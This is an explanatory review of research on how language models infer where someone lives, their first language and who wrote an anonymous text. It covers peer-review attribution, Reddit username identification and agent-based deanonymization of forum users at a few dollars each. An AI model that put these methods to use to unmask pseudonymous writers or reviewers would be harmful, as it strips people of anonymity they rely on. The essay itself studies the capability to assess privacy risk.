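- 17 had given themselves away by how they wrote and what they wrote about, including dialect, slang, local TV and radio, transit lines, events and sports teams.
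- 23 were mostly lucky guesses, in which a model worked out the metropolitan area, named the centre of a city and happened to be close.

This is weak evidence that writing style alone reveals where someone lives. The 17 users are 1% of everyone tested, and their group combines dialect with transit lines and sports teams as clues, so style alone may have located none of them. But a 1 km threshold is an unfair test of style, because dialects cover whole cities or regions and can't identify a neighbourhood. Style may have contributed more to the much larger number of guesses that got the metropolitan area right, but Anthropic gives no similar breakdown for those.

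The results may not apply to other people online. *A Guide to Using Social Media as a Geospatial Lens* (2026) notes that geotagged posts are rare on most platforms. People who publish their coordinates may also be more willing to name bars and dormitories. But Anthropic suspects that its restrictions limited the models' performance, and that the models would do better with the open web and several rounds of research on each person.

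The models often tried to identify people in order to locate them. One user had posted a memorial to a grandmother that included her surname. Mythos 5 and Mythos Preview each looked up the surname or searched genealogy records, and found the right metropolitan area for the family. The user lived about 90 km from where the models guessed.

### First language as a test of style

Style is easier to isolate when people write in a second language. Researchers can give a model essays by learners of English, hide the names and places, and ask for each writer's first language. *Native Language Identification with Large Language Models* (Zhang and Salle, 2023) was the first study to try this with large language models. Given only an instruction, GPT-4 was right 91.7% of the time on a standard set of essays by speakers of 11 languages, compared with 9% for random guessing. It cited spelling errors,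 sentence structure and phrases translated word for word to justify its answers.

Uluslu, Gales and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring L1 Backgrounds from L2 English with LLM Token Probabilities*, got better results without asking for an answer at all. They put a sentence in front of each essay stating that an English learner with a certain first language had written it. They then measured how much probability the model gave to the essay that followed. For an essay x made up of tokens s₁ to sₙ, the score for a language L is

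log p(x | L) = log p(s₁ | L) + log p(s₂ | L, s₁) + … + log p(sₙ | L, s₁, …, sₙ₋₁)

They repeated this for every candidate language and chose the one with the highest score. If an essay becomes easier to predict once the model has read that its author speaks Turkish, that is evidence that the author does.

With Llama 3.1 70B, an open-weight model, the method identified the right language out of nine for 96.0% of the essays in one dataset and 92.0% in another. The researchers had masked personal names, places, nationalities and non-English words. The first dataset has long been public, so the model may have seen some of it in training, but the second was not public when Meta released Llama 3.1. Accuracy rose most as texts lengthened from about 50 to 150 words. With a smaller version of Llama, asking directly for the language was only about half as accurate as comparing probabilities, so asking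 a model directly can greatly underestimate what it can tell from a text.

Spelling mistakes can't account for all of this. Uluslu and colleagues also tested the model on speech-recognition transcripts of spoken English, and it chose correctly among six languages 84.1% of the time. The speakers' spelling couldn't have affected these transcripts, although an accent could have led the software to mishear particular words. Grammar and word choice probably provide much of the information.

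These are strong results for inference from style, but they concern a writer's origin more than residence. A native Turkish speaker may live in Ankara, Berlin or Chicago. The task is also easier than it would be online, because the models chose from a short list and every writer was still learning English. None of these experiments tests whether a model can tell native English speakers in, say, Ohio from those in Pennsylvania by their prose.

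Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 describes an early version of the model replying in Russian to a despairing message in English from someone drinking vodka at three in the morning while their mother slept in the next room. A tool that describes the model's internal activity in words had already produced a reference to Russian at the sixth word, well before "vodka". The case is sometimes described as the model recognising a native Russian speaker from half a dozen English words. But Anthropic wrote only that the model assumed the user's native language was Russian, and did not report whether that was true.

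Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, later looked for the cause. The model still answered in Russian when they changed "vodka" to "champagne". They then found faulty examples in its fine-tuning data, in which the prompt had been translated into English but the reply had not. Such examples would teach a model to look for traces of another language in ordinary English, which Anthropic had not intended. The researchers call the cues the model picked up spurious. Nobody has published how often its guesses were right.

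## How well can they name the author of an unsigned text?

Stylometry, the statistical study of writing style, had its best-known success in 1964. Alexander Hamilton, James Madison and John Jay had published the *Federalist* papers under a shared pseudonym in 1787 and 1788, and Hamilton and Madison both later claimed to have written twelve of them. The statisticians Frederick Mosteller and David Wallace counted common words in essays of undisputed authorship and found, for example, that Hamilton often wrote "upon" and Madison hardly ever did. Writers choose such words out of habit, whatever the subject, and the counts indicated that Madison wrote all twelve disputed papers. In 2012, *On the Feasibility of Internet-Scale Author Identification*, by Arvind Narayanan and colleagues, extended the approach to 100,000 blogs. Given a few posts without the author's name, their program picked the right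 blog more than 20% of the time. When it answered only if it was confident, more than 80% of its answers were right, but it identified only about half as many writers.

Both methods compared the unsigned text with samples from every candidate on a list. *AIDBench* (Wen, Guo and Zhang, 2024) calls this task closed-set attribution when the list is certain to include the true author, and open-set attribution when it may not. A closed list makes the task much easier, because the method can name the closest match even if it isn't very close.

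Without a list of candidates, a model has to produce the right name out of everyone who writes. Choosing between Hamilton and Madison takes as much information as one yes-or-no answer. Choosing among 100,000 blogs takes about 17 such answers, and choosing among all the people alive takes about 33. The model also has no writing samples to consult, so it must rely on what its weights already hold about a person's prose, and it can't recognise anyone absent from its training data.

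In 2024 language models still did poorly on much easier versions of the task. Wen and colleagues gave them pairs of articles from *The Guardian* and asked whether the same person had written both. To make the topic misleading, they chose pairs by one author on different topics and pairs by two authors on the same topic. Half of the pairs were true matches. OpenAI's GPT-4-turbo found about half of these, and 74% of the pairs it labelled as matches were correct. Baichuan2, a Chinese model, labelled nearly every pair a match.

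### Kelsey Piper's test

The 125-word passage that Piper gave Claude Opus 4.7 in April 2026 opened a column about *Servant of the People*, a Ukrainian television comedy. Piper often publishes political commentary, so the subject already narrowed the list of likely authors. ChatGPT guessed the commentator Matt Yglesias, and Google's Gemini guessed Scott Alexander.

The other passages that Piper describes in The Argument were less like Piper's published work. Claude identified Piper as the author of a school progress report, a film review and part of a fantasy novel, though it needed about 500 words of the novel. It also identified Piper from a college application essay written 15 years earlier, in what Piper now considers a much worse style. ChatGPT named Piper for the film review and the essay too. The essay was about competitive debating, which Piper concedes may have been a clue.

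A chatbot can also learn who is asking from the user's account. Piper therefore used a private window with the memory feature off, had a friend repeat the tests on his own computer, and sent the passage through the API, the interface that programmers use. The answer was the same each time. One reader who tried to repeat the test kept getting Alexander and Yglesias, then noticed a list of favourite writers in their account settings. After the reader deleted the list, Claude repeatedly answered "Kelsey Piper".

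Claude failed to identify Piper's friends who publish little under their own names. Given one friend's messages from a private chat group, it guessed Piper and another member of the group. For other passages, it named other mutual friends. Piper attributes this to people picking up habits of style from their social circles, which means even a wrong guess can be uncomfortably close to the author.

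Another reader suggested that Opus 4.7 may have learned from its training data that Piper asks chatbots to guess authors, as Piper does with every major new model. If few other people do this, Piper is a good guess whenever somebody asks. This would explain why Claude named Piper for a friend's messages and for an essay in an immature style. Piper's prompt for the film review also said that the passage was one in a series testing how many words the model needed, which could have been a strong hint.

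A similar experiment by a much less well-known writer suggests that this is not the whole explanation. In *Claude knows who you are*, Stevens describes giving Claude two new paragraphs about a move from Brazilian jiu-jitsu, a subject on which Stevens had published almost nothing. Claude reliably named Stevens. It did not do so when given only the introductory part of the prompt, so the paragraphs must have contributed something. But Stevens had told Claude in the prompt that it had already identified the writer from published work, which implied that the writer was someone it could know. Gwern's *‘truesight (stylometry)’ directory* lists posts from 2026 that report the same ability for two other writers, Linch and Olli Järviniemi.

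Mills, however, reports in *Anonymity Is Fine If You're Not Famous* that he or she was still not recognised after pasting in a whole published post that accidentally included the blog's title. Mills argues that Claude matches a text to a niche and then names the best-known writer in it, which for Piper's niche is Piper. This explanation fits the mistakes about Piper's friends at least as well as the guessing-game theory does. It fits the Stevens case less well, because Stevens is a minor blogger and would not be the default answer.

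The guessing game and Piper's prominence may both have made Claude more likely to answer "Kelsey Piper". A fair test of either explanation would count how often Claude gives that answer for texts by others in the same circle. Piper's handful of passages from friends is too small a sample for this. Neither explanation could account for success with thousands of people who are not famous and have never played the game.

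### A test on 18,677 texts

Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) ran a test on that scale in *Frontier models need only one text*. They gave five models one text at a time and asked who had written it. The models had no web access, list of candidates or writing samples. The researchers removed bylines and similar direct clues, and ran nearly all of the tests through APIs to keep account details out. In an early run through Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, the model had quoted the account holder's email address when attributing a text the account holder had written.

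Some of the 18,677 texts were private peer reviews, which are reports on papers submitted for publication. The reviewers' names had never been public, so no model could have memorised who wrote which review. The other texts had appeared online after 22 September 2026, the day Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5. Claude Fable 5.2 came out in November, but its knowledge ends in June.

The table gives the percentage of texts for which each model named the right author.

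| Kind of text (number) | Fable 5.2 | Opus 5.5 | Gemini 4 Argon | GPT-6.1 Sol | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICML 2020 reviews (15,136) | 55 | 49 | 38 | 22 | 5 |
| Other private reviews (398) | 56 | 41 | 41 | 9 | 3 |
| Research papers (120) | 46 | 35 | 32 | 23 | 8 |
| Stories (206) | 32 | 20 | 19 | 23 | 2 |
| Reddit comments (1,258) | 31 | 17 | 10 | 5 | 5 |
| Public reviews (1,559) | 21 | 15 | 17 | 13 | 6 |

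The International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) is one of the largest in its field. Hal Daumé III, a co-author of the study, had access to the 2020 reviews, written by 3,342 people, because he was one of that year's programme chairs. He ran this part alone, with approval from a university ethics board, and the team published only totals. Fable 5.2 named the right reviewer for 55% of the reviews when allowing for differences such as an abbreviated first name, and for 50% when counting only exact matches.

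A review reveals its field, so a model that reads one is in effect choosing among thousands of machine-learning researchers. That is far fewer people than everyone who writes, but still many more than the two candidates for the disputed *Federalist* papers. Random guessing among the 3,342 reviewers would be right about once in 3,000 tries, and the models did not have a list of their names.

The other private reviews came from only six people, four of whom co-wrote the study, so the average accuracy on these reviews depends heavily on who those six are. Opus 5.5 correctly named the writer of 66% of the ordinary reviews by the two most senior people and 23% of those by the other four. Fable 5.2 named the writer of 68% of the ordinary reviews and 31% of the meta-reviews, which are much shorter.

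The papers were recent ones on language technology, and naming any one of a paper's authors counted as correct. This inflates the score for papers relative to the others. Specialised programs also had some success with papers well before language models did. Desai and colleagues cite work from 2003 that identified authors 40 to 45% of the time from citations alone, and later systems that reached 73% using both the text and references.

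On Reddit the models had to give the user's exact username. The comments came from 32 forums on subjects such as programming, physics and history, and each had at least 200 words of the user's own text. Most Reddit comments are much shorter and would presumably be harder to attribute. Fable 5.2 identified the writer of 79% of the comments in a forum on the programming language C++, but only 13% in one where people ask anthropologists questions. The researchers suggest that developers may collect more text from programming forums because it helps models write code. The most active users contributed the most comments and were also the easiest to recognise, so the average over users (24%) is lower than the average over comments. Fable 5.2 got at least one comment right for 26% of users.

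The public reviews came from 47 journals outside machine learning. Scores on them were low partly because of AI-written text. Pangram, a commercial detector, classified 770 of the 1,559 reviews as AI-written, and none of the models named the human reviewer for more than 4% of these. Fable 5.2 scored 39% on the rest. It scored 78% on 90 reviews from *Nature* and its sister journals, whose reviewers are often prominent.

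Fable 5.2 nearly doubled Opus 5.5's score on the Reddit test less than two months after Opus came out. Both models ran at their default settings, which gave Fable more reasoning effort. DeepSeek's open-weight model scored poorly on every test, so the ability was not universal among models of late 2026.

Longer texts were easier to attribute. Fable 5.2 recognised the author of 14% of the stories under 500 words and 43% of those over 4,000. There were only about 30 stories in each group, and the longer ones may have had better-known authors. Still, all the models showed the same pattern, and a longer text gives them more style and content to work with.

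Luck played a small part in these scores. Across five runs on the Reddit comments, Fable 5.2's accuracy stayed between 29.9% and 31.1%. It was right all five times on 25% of the comments, wrong all five times on 63%, and varied on the other 12%. When it changed its answer, it usually went from one wrong name to another. A model's rating of how well it knows a person, given without seeing the text, predicted which people it would recognise.

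### Confidence and wrong answers

Even an accuracy of 31% could worry an anonymous writer, because the models' answers came with confidence levels, and Fable 5.2's were a very good guide to which names were correct. On the recent public texts, a quarter of its answers had a confidence of at least 25%. Of these, 87% were correct, and they included about four fifths of all its correct answers. Anyone who ignored the rest would lose few correct names and avoid most of the wrong ones.

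A model is well calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right. Fable 5.2 was underconfident, with an average confidence of 17% and an accuracy of 27%. Opus 5.5 was also underconfident, but less so. DeepSeek's model was overconfident, with an average confidence of 43% and an accuracy of about 5%. When its stated confidence was at least 25%, only 7% of its answers were correct, compared with just over half for Gemini 4 Argon and GPT-6.1 Sol.

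How reliable a confident answer is also depends on who the writers are. In this test, about 3% of all Fable 5.2's answers were wrong but given with at least 25% confidence. If the model made such mistakes equally often on a site where it could recognise only one writer in a hundred, it would give about three wrong names for every right one. A stricter threshold reduces this problem, since only 0.3% of the answers were both wrong and given with at least 80% confidence. Desai and colleagues conclude that the strongest model's confident answers can almost always be trusted. That holds for the writers they tested, who included many active researchers and frequent posters, but might not hold for the general public.

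Wrong answers can still be informative, as they were with Piper's friends. Desai and colleagues had 34 models from 11 companies write stories, news articles and opinion pieces, then asked Fable 5.2 which company's model had written each text, again without a list. It named the right company for nearly all the texts from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, but for only 35% of those from the other eight companies. It attributed almost everything by Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 to Claude, even though it had correctly identified most texts from Moonshot's two previous models. US agencies have reported that Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on Claude's outputs, and a separate count of common words and punctuation also placed Kimi K3 closest to Claude. Fable 5.2's errors may therefore reflect Claude's influence on Kimi K3's writing.

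### Style or subject matter?

Mosteller and Wallace used common words because these depend little on a text's subject. A language model can use anything in the text, including the topic, the opinions and the works it cites. The plainest clue in a peer review is a reference to the reviewer's own papers. Of the 1,559 public reviews, 106 contained such a reference, and Fable 5.2 named the reviewer for 80% of these, compared with 17% of the others.

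Daumé's approval did not cover further experiments on the ICML reviews, so nobody has checked how many of them contain such references. If the share is the same as in the public reviews, about 7%, self-citation could account for at most 7 of the 55 percentage points. Machine-learning reviewers may cite themselves more often, but self-citation could explain the result only if they did so in most of their reviews.

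A model can also identify an author from the subject matter if it knows who works on a problem, even if it doesn't recognise anyone's writing style. Desai and colleagues tested this on 34 recent papers that Pangram classified as human-written. They gave Opus 5.5 five keywords for each paper's topic and asked it to name one senior and one early-career researcher working on the problem. At least one of the two was an author of the paper in 12% of cases. With the title and abstract, the figure rose to 53%. When Opus read the full main text and was asked who wrote it, one of its two names was right for 76% of the papers.

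The researchers conclude from this that recognising a paper's authors requires the full text and not just the topic. The keyword results do show that a rough idea of the topic is far from enough. But the comparison can't separate style from content, because an abstract contains its authors' prose as well as a summary of their subject, and the full text adds technical detail and discussion of earlier work along with more prose. The wording of the question also changed. The gap between 53% and 76% is a difference of only eight papers out of 34.

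A second comparison, between a paper's abstract and a review of the paper, is cleaner because different people wrote the two texts. The researchers gave Opus 5.5 the title and abstract, which reveal the reviewer's probable field but contain none of the reviewer's prose, and asked who had reviewed the paper. Opus named the right person for only 2% of 789 reviews, partly because many people could review a given paper. When it read the reviews themselves, it named the right person for 28%. Most of the information therefore came from the review, though this includes the reviewer's opinions and expertise as well as style.

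The models seem to combine style and content. One signed review in *Nature Sustainability* came from a reviewer who described themselves as "primarily a wellbeing researcher", discussed a specialised debate about economic growth and happiness, and used British spelling. Few people fit all three clues, though many fit each one. Fable 5.2 named the right reviewer with 27% confidence. It was 93% confident that Joyce Carol Oates had written a new story in *The New Yorker*, and cited the story's broken-off sentences and menacing subject. The model gave these clues as its reasons, but they may not be what produced its answers.

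The evidence suggests that topic alone is rarely enough to identify an author, but nobody has measured how well models can do it from style alone. Piper's and Stevens's passages on unfamiliar subjects offer some evidence about style because their content gave the model little help. A systematic test would use new texts by many writers, each on a subject the writer had never written about.

### Short lists and web searches

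Other researchers have made the task easier, either by supplying candidates or by letting the model look people up. In *Large Language Models Threaten Double-blind Review*, Gloire and Mitra (2026) gave models a paper's title and abstract, along with five names, one of which was the paper's last author. The other four usually worked on similar topics. The papers dated from 2024 and 2025, after the stated end of the models' training data, and the researchers removed any they could match to earlier versions online. Qwen2.5-72B, an open-weight model from Alibaba, ranked the last author first for 42% of the papers. Twenty graduate researchers in machine learning, who judged five papers each, did so 11% of the time.

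Gloire and Mitra describe this as a nearly fourfold improvement over people. But random guessing among five names is right 20% of the time, so the human researchers, at 11%, did worse than chance. In 100 judgements, bad luck alone would seldom produce a score that low. The participants may have preferred better-known names to the right ones. The 20% expected from guessing is a better baseline than the human score, and the model did about twice as well as guessing.

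The model's success depended heavily on which other names were on the list. When the four wrong candidates were drawn at random from many fields, it ranked the true author first 69% of the time. With a stricter selection of similar researchers, Llama 3 70B, the other model in the study, reached 37%. A large part of the ability is therefore matching a topic to the people who work on it. Gloire and Mitra attribute the rest to how researchers frame problems and say they excluded stylistic cues. But titles and abstracts are the researchers' own prose, so some style must have remained.

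They first asked for names without providing a list, but the answers were too sparse and inconsistent to analyse. Desai and colleagues, using much newer models, did not need a list. From the title and abstract alone, Opus 5.5 named an author for about half of the 34 papers it was given, although it had two guesses per paper and naming any co-author counted as correct.

Lermen, Paleka and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, studied what models can do with web search. They collected 338 users of Hacker News, a technology forum, whose identities were known because they had linked to their LinkedIn pages. A language model summarised each user's posts and removed names, usernames and identifying links. An AI agent then tried to identify each person. It identified 226 of the 338 correctly, a recall (the share of all targets found) of 67%. It named the wrong person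 25 times and mostly declined to answer in the remaining cases, so its precision (the share of its answers that were right) was 90%. Each attempt cost between one and four dollars.

This result is weak evidence of how well models recognise an author's prose, because the agent worked from a summary of facts about the person, such as their career and interests. A skilled investigator could use the same facts. Lermen and colleagues argue that the main change is speed, since work that might take a person hours now takes minutes.

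They also tested whether models could match accounts on different sites without searching the open web. At 99% precision, their system linked 45% of the Hacker News users to the right LinkedIn profile, while an older method for linking anonymous records linked 0.1%. At the same precision, the system found only 2.8% of the matches when linking people across Reddit's film forums.

Lermen and colleagues write that the web-search capability "comes for free", because they prompted existing agents without special training. This capability is unintended in a weaker sense than Claude's recognition of Piper. Companies do train agents to search the web and weigh what they find, and identifying a person uses the same skills. No comparable everyday task requires a model to recall whose prose a paragraph resembles.

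The 67% also comes from unusually easy cases. People who link to their LinkedIn pages aren't trying to hide, and the researchers say the edited profiles were much easier to identify than most pseudonymous accounts. A smaller test came closer to real anonymity. Anthropic had published interviews with 125 scientists about their use of AI, after removing some identifying details. Lermen and colleagues tried their agent on the 33 who had talked about their past research. It named 11 people. The researchers had no list of the true identities, so they checked the names by hand and judged nine to be right.

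## Why would learning to predict text teach a model who wrote it and where?

During pretraining, a model's only task is to predict the next token. The next token often depends on who is writing and where they live, so a model that can infer these things from the start of a text will predict the rest of it better. Training for prediction could therefore teach a model to infer authors and places even if no developer wanted it to.

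Statisticians use the term "latent variable" for an unstated fact that influences a text, such as who wrote it, the author's home town or first language, or the year it was written. The same argument applies to each of these, but it is easiest to follow for authors.

### Averaging over possible authors

Suppose a model has read part of a text without knowing who wrote it. The best prediction it can make is a weighted average over everyone who might be the author:

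p(next | text) = Σₐ p(a | text) × p(next | a, text)

Here "text" is everything so far, "next" is a possible next token, and a is a possible author. The vertical bar means "given". The weight p(a | text) is the probability that a is the author, given the text, and p(next | a, text) is the probability that this author would continue with that token. Σₐ means adding up the results for all possible authors. The formula follows from the basic rules of probability, so it holds whatever the authors are like.

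The weight on each possible author a changes as the text goes on. By Bayes' rule, this weight, p(a | text), is proportional to p(a) × p(text | a), or how likely the author was before any text was seen multiplied by how likely that author was to write this text.

For example, a text might be equally likely to be by either of two authors. Where either "while" or "whilst" would fit, one author writes "whilst" 2% of the time and the other 0.1%. The chance of "whilst" at the first such place is the average of the two, 1.05%. If "whilst" does appear there, the first author is 20 times as likely as the second to have written it, so the probability of the first author rises from 50% to about 95%. The chance of "whilst" at the next such place is then 0.952 × 2% + 0.048 × 0.1%, or 1.91%.

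If a second "whilst" appears, the model's loss on it is lower by log₂(1.91/1.05), or about 0.86 bits. (Doubling the probability given to the right token lowers the loss by one bit, which equals 0.69 on the natural-log scale.) But most of the time "while" appears instead, and then the higher estimate for "whilst" makes the loss slightly higher. On average, noticing the first "whilst" lowers the loss by about 0.004 bits at the next place where either word would fit. That gain is tiny, but writers also differ in their punctuation, sentence length, favourite subjects and use of thousands of other words.

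### Where the idea comes from

*An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (Xie et al., 2021) uses this reasoning to explain how GPT-3 picks up a task from examples in its prompt. When a prompt lists Albert Einstein as German and Mahatma Gandhi as Indian, then ends with "Marie Curie was", GPT-3 gives the highest probability to "Polish". On this account, the model infers that it is reading something like a series of short biographies and continues accordingly. In the paper's version of the formula above, a "concept", roughly a type of document, takes the place of the author.

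They proved that a model which fits its training data exactly will settle on the right concept as it sees more examples, if the concepts are distinct enough and a simple random process generated the documents. They also trained small models on artificial documents and found that learning from a prompt depended on the documents having such hidden concepts.

*Language Models as Agent Models* (Andreas, 2022) applied the idea to authors, using an imaginary encyclopedia. A third of its authors believe one set of statements, a third believe a different set, and the rest believe both sets, including the contradictions. Each article has a single author. Andreas generated 10,000 articles of ten statements each and trained a small network to predict them, without labeling the authors. To predict the rest of an article well, the network had to infer which type of author had written it. After five tokens,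 a simple classifier could identify the type from the network's internal state with 98% accuracy.

Telling three types of author apart is far easier than recognising one journalist among thousands. But Andreas cites a similar result with real text. In 2017, Radford and colleagues trained a network on 82 million Amazon reviews without the star ratings. The network learned to track whether a reviewer liked the product, and a single unit inside it could predict good or bad ratings with 92% accuracy.

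Riechers, Bigelow and colleagues (2025) give a more general proof in *Next-token pretraining implies in-context learning*. If the training documents come from many different sources, any network that learns to predict them well must become less uncertain as it reads further into a document, because the earlier tokens help show which source the document came from. For written text, they expect a model to narrow down the language, then the genre, the author and the author's attitude. In their experiments, small networks trained on artificial sequences approached the loss the theory predicted at each position. The proof covers only texts of the same kind as the training data, so it doesn't guarantee that a model trained on Piper's journalism will recognise Piper's school progress reports.

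### How much is it worth to know the author?

Somebody could also simply tell the model who the author is. The average amount this would save on the next token is the mutual information between the author and that token, given the text so far:

I(a; next | text) = H(next | text) − H(next | a, text)

H is entropy, the average loss of the best possible predictor. The first term is its loss when it has only the text, and the second is its loss when it is also given the author. A predictor that already makes the best use of the text can't gain more than this difference, on average, from the extra information. The difference is zero if the author has no effect on the next token or if the text already identifies the author. In the "whilst" example, knowing the author reduces the loss by about 0.008 bits at the first suitable place, but by only 0.001 bits once a "whilst" has appeared.

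Over a whole text, these savings can't add up to more than the initial uncertainty about the author. With N equally likely authors, that uncertainty is log₂ N bits, so the average saving over n tokens is at most log₂(N)/n bits per token. *The Mystery of In-Context Learning* (2023) reports a bound of the same form for models that must infer which of N sources they are reading. With 100,000 equally likely bloggers, knowing the author saves at most 17 bits in total, or 0.017 bits per token over a thousand tokens.

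This limit applies only to a predictor that works out the author as it reads. A predictor that kept treating all the authors as equally likely would incur extra loss throughout the text. Training therefore rewards adapting to a writer's habits much more than having the writer's identity in advance.

### Evidence from real authors

The argument assumes that authors differ enough to affect a model's predictions. Stropkay, Chen and colleagues tested this on eight authors, including Jane Austen, Charles Dickens and Mark Twain, in *A Stylometric Application of Large Language Models* (2025). For each author, they trained a small version of GPT-2 from scratch on about 643,000 tokens of that author's books, stopping every model at the same training loss. They then measured the models' loss on held-out books. In all ten repetitions, the model trained on an author's other books predicted that author's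 unseen book best.

Books by the same author often share subjects and even characters, so the researchers repeated the test with parts of the text masked. Models given only content words, such as nouns and verbs, reliably picked up the patterns of six of the eight authors. Models given only function words, such as "the" and "upon", did so for five, and models given only each word's part of speech did so for three. Both vocabulary and style therefore carry information about the author, while grammar alone carries less.

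The researchers also trained models on the *Oz* books of L. Frank Baum and Ruth Plumly Thompson, who continued the series. The models still matched a book set outside Oz to the right author. They also attributed the disputed fifteenth *Oz* book to Thompson, which is now the accepted view.

A general-purpose model is trained on many authors, not just one like each of these models, so it has to infer which author wrote the text it is predicting. In *One-shot Style Transfer LLM log-probabilities for Authorship Attribution and Verification*, Miralles-González, Huertas-Tato and colleagues (2025) found that ordinary pretrained models do this to some extent. They had a model rewrite two texts in a neutral style. They then gave a pretrained model both versions of the first text as an example, followed by the neutral version of the second, and measured how much probability it assigned to the second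 text's original wording. The neutral version of the second text already supplied its content, so the example helped mainly by showing a style. If the example made the original wording easier to predict, the same person had probably written both texts.

Nobody had trained these models to attribute texts. On two collections of fan fiction, a Llama model with 8 billion parameters chose the right author from a list 70% and 89% of the time, compared with 52% and 72% for a model with 1 billion. On a collection of office emails, both were right only about 22% of the time. *Large Language Models and Forensic Linguistics* (2025) describes a related method in which Llama 3 70B, given one sample from each of ten authors, picked the right author about 85% of the time.

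It is harder to say how much an individual's style helps a model predict each word. Welch, Kummerfeld and colleagues (2020), in *Exploring the Value of Personalized Word Embeddings*, adapted a small language model to individual writers and reduced its perplexity by 4.7%. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely words the model is choosing among, so this is a reduction of about 0.07 bits per word. Shao, Mantravadi and colleagues (2020), in *Examination and Extension of Strategies for Improving Personalized Language Modeling via Interpolation*, got an average improvement of 5.2% on Reddit users, and more than 80% of the users benefited. A modern model would probably gain less from being adapted to a writer, because it already adjusts to the text it has read so far.

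### From a style to a name

A model can adapt to a writer's style without linking it to a name. To answer "Kelsey Piper", it must also have learned which name goes with the style. It learns this from bylines, usernames and signatures, which are part of the text it is trained to predict.

An article that ends with its author's name is in effect a training example for authorship attribution. Suppose 1,000 people seem to the model equally likely to have written it. The model's loss on the name is then about 10 bits. If the article's style and subject had made the model 50% sure of the right person, the loss would be only 1 bit. That reduction of 9 bits is more than a thousand times the reduction from knowing the author at the first suitable place for "whilst".

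In *Beyond URLs*, Fan, Hashemi and colleagues (2025) added labels to the ends of documents to see whether predicting them would help a model learn. With detailed labels for topic and format, their model needed 20% less training text to reach the same average score on general benchmarks. Adding web addresses before or after the documents also made it easier to tell from the model's internal state which of 13 journalists had written a *Guardian* article.

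Most bylines come at the top, where they are less useful for teaching attribution. The model has to predict the name before it has read the article, and then learns to predict the article from the name, whereas attribution requires predicting the name from the article. Bayes' rule gives a way to convert one prediction into the other, but a neural network does not necessarily apply it. A model that has learned a fact only in the form "A is B" often can't answer who or what B is, a failure known as the reversal curse.

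An experiment with artificial languages suggests that labels at the top of a document may even do some harm. Higuchi, Nishikawa and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?*, put labels before half of their training documents to show which grammar had produced each one. The models predicted documents much better when given a label, but without one they were worse than models trained without labels at inferring the grammar from a short passage. Those trained with detailed labels did no better than chance after five tokens. The difference mostly disappeared after 50 to 100 tokens. However, these models never had to predict the labels, whereas models in ordinary pretraining do have to predict bylines. Names on the web also appear both before and after the text, since letters end with signatures and people often quote a passage before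 naming its author.

### Connecting separate documents

A writer's work is usually spread over many documents, which developers shuffle before training. Soni, Kunjadiya and colleagues (2026) point out in *Addressing the Ecological Fallacy in Larger LMs with Human Context* that standard training therefore treats one person's texts as unrelated. When they gave an 8-billion-parameter Llama model people's earlier texts along with their book reviews, a simple classifier using the model's internal state became slightly worse at predicting the star ratings. The classifier improved only after they trained the model further on documents grouped by author. Ordinary pretraining had evidently not taught the model to use a person's other writing well.

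A model may still combine in its weights what it learns from separate documents. *Connecting the Dots* (Treutlein et al., 2024) tested this by fine-tuning GPT-3.5 on distances between known cities and invented names such as "City 50337". Each training document gave a single distance or compass direction, with some random error, and every known city was at least 2,000 km away. No single document could identify City 50337, but together they showed that it was Paris. When asked to name each of five such cities, with no distances in the prompt and no written reasoning, the model answered correctly 56% of the time on average. It could also often pick out a typical food of the city's country.

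This is similar to learning about a person from a username and many posts that each reveal a little. GPT-3.5 failed at the task when the researchers put up to 200 of the documents in its prompt instead of training it on them, so it had probably worked out the cities during training. GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5. The researchers also trained GPT-3.5 on the inputs and outputs of arithmetic functions with meaningless names. When they later described a function, the model could give its name. This is closer to author identification, which also goes from a pattern to a label.

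Later experiments found that models can also infer something about the source of a text. *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences* (2026) describes an experiment in which Betley and colleagues trained a model to give 19th-century names for birds, and it then behaved more generally as if it were living in that century. *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025) mentions a model that described itself as risky after training only on risky choices.

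These results show that models can connect documents, but doing so during pretraining is harder in several ways. Treutlein and colleagues used thousands of documents about each of five world-famous cities, all similar in form and with nothing irrelevant mixed in. Even so, the results varied widely and were poor for more complicated patterns. A blogger's posts make up a tiny part of a training set and cover many subjects. But each post may contain hundreds of clues, while each document in the experiment had only one.

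### From captions to places

For photos, the latent variable is the place. A model that learns to write the text accompanying a picture is in effect estimating

p(caption | photo) = Σₚₗₐ꜀ₑ p(place | photo) × p(caption | place, photo)

If a photo's caption is "Marina State Beach", the model has to predict the name of the place. Recognising the place also helps the model predict captions that don't name it. For example, "We drove down from San Francisco this morning" is far more likely beside a photo from Monterey than beside one from Portugal.

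Models may find it easier to learn to identify places than authors. Thousands of unrelated people photograph the same beach and write its name, whereas a little-known writer's name may appear only beside that person's own work. Inferring where a writer lives may also be easier, because a model can learn the clues from other people's text. For example, many people in Melbourne mention both the city and hook turns, so a model can learn to connect the two and apply that to a new writer who mentions only hook turns.

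Riechers and colleagues expect their result to hold for images and other kinds of data as well as text, because the proof does not depend on what the tokens represent. But they tested it only on artificial sequences, and many models that take images as input are trained to predict only the accompanying words. The argument makes it plausible that models learned geolocation from captions, but it does not show how much the captions contributed.

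### Objections to the argument

The formula describes the best possible predictions, but a network may come close to them without representing any author. In the "whilst" example, it would only have to learn that a rare word is likely to appear again once it has appeared. Riechers and colleagues trained small networks on text that mentioned either Mr Dursley, from *Harry Potter*, or Mr Wonka, from *Charlie and the Chocolate Factory*. After one of the names had appeared, the networks confidently predicted it again. They could do this by copying the name, without having learned anything about either book. Predicting text also doesn't require telling two authors apart if their texts continue in the same way.

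Even when a model's predictions depend on who wrote a text, it may be unable to identify the author when asked. *Inspection and Control of Self-Generated-Text Recognition Ability in Llama3-8b-Instruct* (2024) compared texts by that model with texts by people and other models. Its own texts were much easier for the model to predict, but how predictable a text was had little relation to the probability it gave of having written it. Uluslu and colleagues saw a similar gap when they asked a model for a writer's first language instead of comparing probabilities.

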